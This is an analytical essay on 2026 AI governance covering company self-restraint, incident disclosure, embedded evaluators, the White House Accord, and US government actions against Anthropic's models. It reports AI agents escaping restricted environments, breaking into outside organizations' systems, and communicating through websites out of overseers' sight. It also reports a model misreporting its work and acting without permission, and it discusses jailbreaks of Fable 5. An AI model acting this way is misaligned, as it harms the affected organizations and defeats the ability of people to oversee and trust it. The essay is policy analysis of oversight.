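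OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet on the 20th. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents search for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

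OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

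These decisions are evidence of restraint. OpenAI made them while preparing to sell shares to the public, and no official ordered them, whereas the Commerce Department imposed a suspension on Anthropic in June. They also show that someone at OpenAI can stop a training run, which outsiders previously had to take on trust.

However, the pauses were short, and each followed an incident that could have exposed the company to lawsuits. Ordinary commercial caution also explains the cancelled release about as well as concern for outsiders does. The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. Customers already had a close substitute in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and few of them would want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as the normal course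 of business.

### A promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

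Anthropic has a serious reason for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But the new condition removes the pledge exactly when keeping it would hurt Anthropic most. California's SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, since it lets developers weaken their own frameworks.

Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. A company's written policy is therefore an imperfect guide to its conduct, since the company may pause without having promised to, or change a promise before it has to keep it.

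In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which was the only step it could take without help from anyone else and the only one that didn't require it to slow down.

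### Discovery and disclosure

Outsiders can judge a company's restraint only if they learn what its models have done. The 2026 record on such disclosure is mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. It later found a fourth. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look, but the break-ins had already happened, and without that disclosure Anthropic might have discovered them much later.

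OpenAI was slower to reveal other incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten websites for unsanctioned communication, which the company hadn't disclosed. The agents had also taken over a German website in the spring. Company officials learned of this weeks before it became public and did not disclose it.

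The Australian case has the clearest dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites |
| August | OpenAI knew of the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government |

The government went 84 days without knowing. Most of that delay came from a failure to discover the intrusion, which a reporting deadline can't fix. But OpenAI also took at least ten days to pass on what it knew. It may have needed some of that time to confirm the facts, though a government whose data has leaked needs to know quickly. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied to intrusions like this one, OpenAI would have had to report by 3 September. It probably wouldn't have had to report at all under the state laws' definitions of an incident, because nobody was hurt. On 9 September, the day before it told Australia, OpenAI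 publicly called for mandatory incident reporting.

OpenAI has since disclosed much more. By late October it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It also told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint against it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these incidents are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

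The lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company might prefer to disclose less. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the 80 cases when he sued on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly would have had less to report. A legal duty to search and report would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing, because it would also apply to companies that now disclose nothing. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress intend to examine how AI companies disclose incidents, and that Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting.

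### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September Amodei promised such evaluators the same level of access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic has largely done so, while OpenAI has kept only part of its promise.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was a questionable choice, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

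Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged conversations, model architecture and a few other kinds of information. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, and METR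 may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organizations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
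- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This is useful work, and OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. But none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved.

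OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That reply is less convincing because Anthropic had already given METR far broader access a month earlier.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less from people who are afraid to talk to them.

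Even generous access wouldn't guarantee a reliable verdict. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other situations.

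Outside evaluators have nevertheless found weaknesses that OpenAI missed. METR and Redwood reported in October that they had discovered several in its internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. An evaluator without a continuing right of access has to trust such assurances.

### The White House Accord

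On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. The companies also promised an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

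The Accord isn't a statute or a contract with penalties, and it gives no agency the power to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company chooses who examines it and largely decides what the controls should be. According to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether those controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls, as with the Illinois audits. The four undertakings don't specify when a developer must delay a release or stop training.

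The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". So far the administration has preferred to set dates instead. It met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the milestones that followed. The table lists these milestones beside the September pledges.

| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
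|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-level access | Six METR staff at the company, with some information closed to them |
| OpenAI: the same | Four assessments with narrower access |
| Amodei's proposal that developers coordinate their pace | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027 |
| Accord: internal team and external auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 |
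| Accord: minimum internal standards for controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: review by an independent board committee | Companies "will aim to" hold it by 31 January 2027 |

It is too early to say whether the companies have kept the Accord. Meeting every deadline would show that they can appoint people and hold meetings, which has some value at companies that had no such arrangements, but it wouldn't show that they would give up a profitable release on an auditor's advice.

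Voluntary promises can still have some legal force once a company makes them in public. California's suit alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

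### How well companies keep their commitments

The White House had obtained an earlier set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how far their public conduct matched eight of these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method counts only what companies disclose, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero.

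The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has experts grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company received more than a D for preparing for catastrophic loss of control. Both studies predate the incidents of 2026, which would have been hard to predict from OpenAI's high marks for published commitments.

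SB 53 made some of these commitments binding by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has several times failed to follow its framework. One allegation, made in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a more specific allegation that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 provides for rating each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea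 AI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and publishes its risk assessments. It had evaluated the models under another internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says this policy has no separate assessment for loss of control.

If the allegation is correct, OpenAI left out a promised rating for the danger that its agents had just made public. The law would give the company little financial reason to do better. If each of the four models counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million, or 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year.

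Developers seem to do exactly what precise obligations require. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General, which allowed it to restructure, required its nonprofit foundation to add one director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a highly critical assessment, finds that OpenAI did so about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of 11. The assessment calls this the bare minimum, but it was also all that the agreement required.

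### When restraint is expensive

A company will hold back without a law when it expects to gain from doing so. In the earlier example, delaying a release by a month was worthwhile for society if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points. The developer would earn $3 billion a year from the release, so a month's delay would lose it $250 million. Because it could lose at most $10 billion in a disaster, it would delay only if that lowered the chance by at least 2.5 points. Voluntary restraint would then delay the most alarming models, but not those for which waiting would lower the chance by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, even though society would benefit from those delays too.

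A richer company, with $100 billion at stake and certain to pay for the harm, would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points, which is more cautious than society needs. But if the delay also let a rival take customers worth $1 billion, the company would require a reduction of 1.25 points. It could therefore look responsible while it was ahead and reckless once it fell behind, even if its concern for safety hadn't changed. Anthropic's revised policy, with its condition about a significant lead, describes almost this pattern.

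To tell durable restraint from the cheap kind, an observer would have to look at decisions made under pressure. The most convincing case would be a developer that

- withheld a model its customers wanted while a competitor was ahead,
- acted on a danger threshold it had published beforehand, rather than in response to a scandal, and
- let outsiders confirm the danger, and later confirm that it had fixed the problem before going on.

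None of the decisions of 2026 clearly meets all three conditions. The September pause comes fairly close to the second, because OpenAI stopped before anyone had reported serious harm, but it did so only in response to an escape. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when Anthropic had a strong new model on the market, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Yet OpenAI's own account suggests that customers wouldn't have liked Astra much.

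It may also be a mistake to count dramatic pauses rather than changed decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions a company changed after someone challenged them, before any stop became necessary. A developer could publish that number without revealing technical secrets, but could easily inflate it with trivial changes, so an embedded evaluator would need to see the decisions behind it.

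Most of this evidence also comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have disclosed their incidents in unusual detail. The public knows much less about what happens during training at other developers. Even if both companies turned out to be trustworthy, a law would still have to deal with a competitor that had made no commitments.

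## Can governments judge AI models and use power over them fairly?

If a law doesn't rely on developers to restrain themselves, it has to rely on someone else's judgement, usually a government's. Officials may lack the staff, access or methods to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Even officials who understand a model well may use their power over it to punish a critic or win a dispute. A bigger testing budget would help only with the first problem. The best evidence on both problems comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

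### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had safeguards meant to block such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

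The US government had seen the models before their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the government, UK AISI and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

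Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company then took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Bessent was already following Mythos because major American banks planned to use it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds competing ones, so Anthropic's setbacks could both hurt and help it.

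On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

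| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

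The two sides describe the hours before the letter differently. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and Amodei had declined. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Both accounts could be true if the government asked first and Amodei thought the evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a product that, by the company's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

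### How good the evidence was

The dispute concerned a "jailbreak", a technique that makes a model do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, while a narrow one unlocks only a particular behaviour. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

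Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in making the flaw look minor. But the other models were already available, so the government could have repeated the comparison and published the result if Anthropic was wrong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, though some of them probably wanted the models for their own work.

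The government's best argument is that the flaw, even if small, might have been an early sign of a large gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards were all that separated the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. Xander Davies, who leads the team at UK AISI that attacks models to find their weaknesses, had written on 9 June that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Nobody has confirmed that American officials relied on this.

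Under the illustrative figures from earlier sections, a model is worth $12 billion a year to society, so losing it for 19 days costs about $600 million. The shutdown would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by at least about 0.3 percentage points. The true loss was probably smaller, since customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. But if those models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated, blocking Amazon's technique made almost no one safer. Only the danger of a broader jailbreak would then justify the order, and officials have never said how likely they thought that was.

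Officials have said little about their own analysis either. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, but Anthropic says he gave no specific details. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he insisted to a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

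Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly. That makes the shutdown harder to understand, though the two judgments could be consistent, because very strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell what CAISI tested before the order or what it advised.

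### An export law used as an off switch

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a separate regulation covering exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries.

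Both powers apply to exports, and it is doubtful that letting someone abroad type questions to Fable 5 counts as one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

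Commerce could answer that access to a model can reveal the technology behind it, because a competitor can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called "distillation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't treated as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. The essay also notes that the military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, whereas Lutnick restricted foreigners of every nationality.

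The law was also a poor fit for the danger. An American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can, but an export control applies only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Fable 5 would have remained available to every American attacker. Because it couldn't, the order in practice took the model off the domestic market, which export-control law gives Commerce no clear power to do. The order also hurt allies. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The order made no exception for allied governments, so by its terms it shut out even the British testers who had examined the model.

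No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so a court may now find that there is nothing left to decide. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A government can get most of what it wants by restricting a model for less than three weeks, before any judge considers whether it had the authority.

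### Fast action without published criteria

The order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days, but this government did so without published criteria. Speed matters because a year-long procedure would be useless if testers found that a public model could help someone start a pandemic. The order is also evidence against sceptics' claim that officials are always too slow to control AI.

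Urgency may explain why Anthropic had no hearing beforehand and, according to Axios's sources, only 90 minutes to take the models down. But it doesn't explain the lack of a standard, because a government can decide in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall. Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but not the letters that make a licence necessary.

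Without a standard, nobody could say what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The company trained a new safety filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also flags more harmless programming requests. Lutnick then found that appropriate safeguards were in place for approved organizations to use Mythos 5, but he didn't say what safeguards would have been inappropriate. He also noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so an outsider can't tell whether the filter or the promise mattered more.

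It was also impossible to check whether the government treated companies alike. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had shown, a consistent rule about that behaviour would have covered it too. Anthropic warned that such a rule would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. Anthropic objected mainly to the process, and had asked Congress that month to create a power to block unsafe releases.

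Part of the problem is that nobody has agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale based on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow,
- how many different kinds of attack it works for,
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and
- how easily someone could discover it.

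On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. With a public scale, the government would have had to dispute that score or explain why a low score was still alarming. But the scale would also apply to the companies writing it, so a government that adopted their draft unchanged would be letting them decide when it could act against them.

### The voluntary system of June 2026

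Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that described a much gentler arrangement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and dated 2 June, gave several agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development was advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

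An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version is therefore a compromise, though the length of access matters less when companies can decline to take part.

The order doesn't rule out mandatory licensing, although people often say it does. Nothing in its section on frontier models may be read "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but the order doesn't stop them from using another law, as Lutnick did ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

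The framework also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold through a classified process, and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because publishing them can show attackers what to look for and lets developers train their models to pass. But the public can't tell whether officials apply a secret threshold evenly.

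The June events also changed what "voluntary" means. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's route. By the time the restrictions ended, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and a significant amount of computing power for government research. At the government's request, OpenAI released its next models on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

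These precautions may all be sensible, and in some respects they go further than the state laws. But companies accepted them under the threat of an unpredictable order, and no statute defines what officials may ask for in return for leaving a product alone. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

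### The Pentagon as customer

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it received Lutnick's letter. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

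In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic seems to be the first American company to receive this kind of designation, which is more common for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

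The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. Elected governments decide how to fight wars, and a commander may not want to depend on software whose maker has trained it to refuse some orders. Like any customer, the Pentagon could also stop buying a product that didn't meet its needs, but it could have done that by cancelling the contract. The designation also restricted what other companies could use and marked Anthropic as a threat to national security.

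Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person" |
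| Whether Anthropic fits | No; it openly enforced limits in a contract | Yes; it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks |
| Motive | The government was retaliating for public criticism | Anthropic's good intentions are irrelevant |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. His court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds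 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Washington ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon may still exclude Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

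Katsas's reasoning could affect more than this contract, because every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulating a product, a defense secretary could exclude any supplier whose safeguards he disliked, as long as he could connect them to national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government version of Claude once the Pentagon was using it. The court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as almost any software company could.

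Within four months, one department punished Anthropic for restricting its model too much and another punished it for restricting its model too little. The two positions can be consistent, since a government may want strict limits on the public and none on its own soldiers. But a company that needs contracts from one department and permission from another has a reason to give way in the first dispute to avoid trouble in the second, even if the government makes no threat. In June Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have made a new dispute with the government especially expensive.

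There is no good evidence that the order against Fable 5 continued the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A different department issued it after a specific report from Amazon and withdrew it in less than three weeks. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release. Yet Judge Lin's finding makes suspicion reasonable, and the government can't easily disprove it without published criteria. A clear standard would have protected Anthropic from favouritism and Lutnick from accusations of it.

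### What public testers can do

UK AISI provides the best evidence here that officials can understand frontier models. Davies wrote that within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5, his team had a jailbreak that got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes make the model carry out several harmful steps in a row. Anthropic had doubled the number of its researchers on this work, but the safeguards it released the model with didn't stop these attacks.

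The institute's finding was consistent with Anthropic's warning at the launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks. But Davies's description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 12 June that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Perhaps the institute hadn't shared its full results, or the company judged the answers harmless. A public tester gives outsiders a second opinion besides the developer's.

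The American testers have much less money than their task requires. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, and Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a less reliable source, gives $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Representative Obernolte believes CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even that would be just 0.5% of the revenue of a single developer earning $20 billion. Kessler's bureau, meanwhile, wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which is about twenty times CAISI's whole operating budget. If Congress agreed, the increase would make the government much better at enforcing restrictions but wouldn't help it decide which models need them.

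CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking the job, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). In June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter doesn't establish that the reports were true. If they were, the public would lose its only way of checking the government's judgement against an expert one, and a developer that disagreed with CAISI would have no published findings to rebut.

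CAISI's mission is also mixed. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists among CAISI's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body that promotes American companies abroad may find it awkward to announce that one of their products is dangerous. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, raises no such conflict. CAISI also didn't need the developer's permission to test that model, because its weights were public.

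Access to closed models depends on the law or the developer's goodwill. The table compares the bodies that test frontier models with those that can restrict them.

| Body | Main role | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models and develops standards | No | No |
| UK AISI | Tests models and studies their risks | No | No |
| US National Security Agency | Decides which models are "covered" under the June order | No, access is voluntary | Not under that order |
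| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Enforces export controls | No general power over AI models | It claims so, but its authority is disputed |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes |

In the United States, the testers who know most about a model can't stop it, and the bureau that stopped Fable 5 relies on others for technical judgement. Separating testing from the power to stop a model has some advantages, because developers may speak more openly to testers who can't punish them, and testers have less reason to adjust their findings to suit a decision. But the separation helps only if whoever decides must ask for the testers' opinion and explain any disagreement with it, which no rule required in June.

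Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, proposes a technically capable agency that would examine how companies build and test their models. She told Axios that tests just before a release are likely to be rushed, because companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly. She prefers regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. A small agency could plan for these, and it would be less likely to learn of a problem only after a launch.

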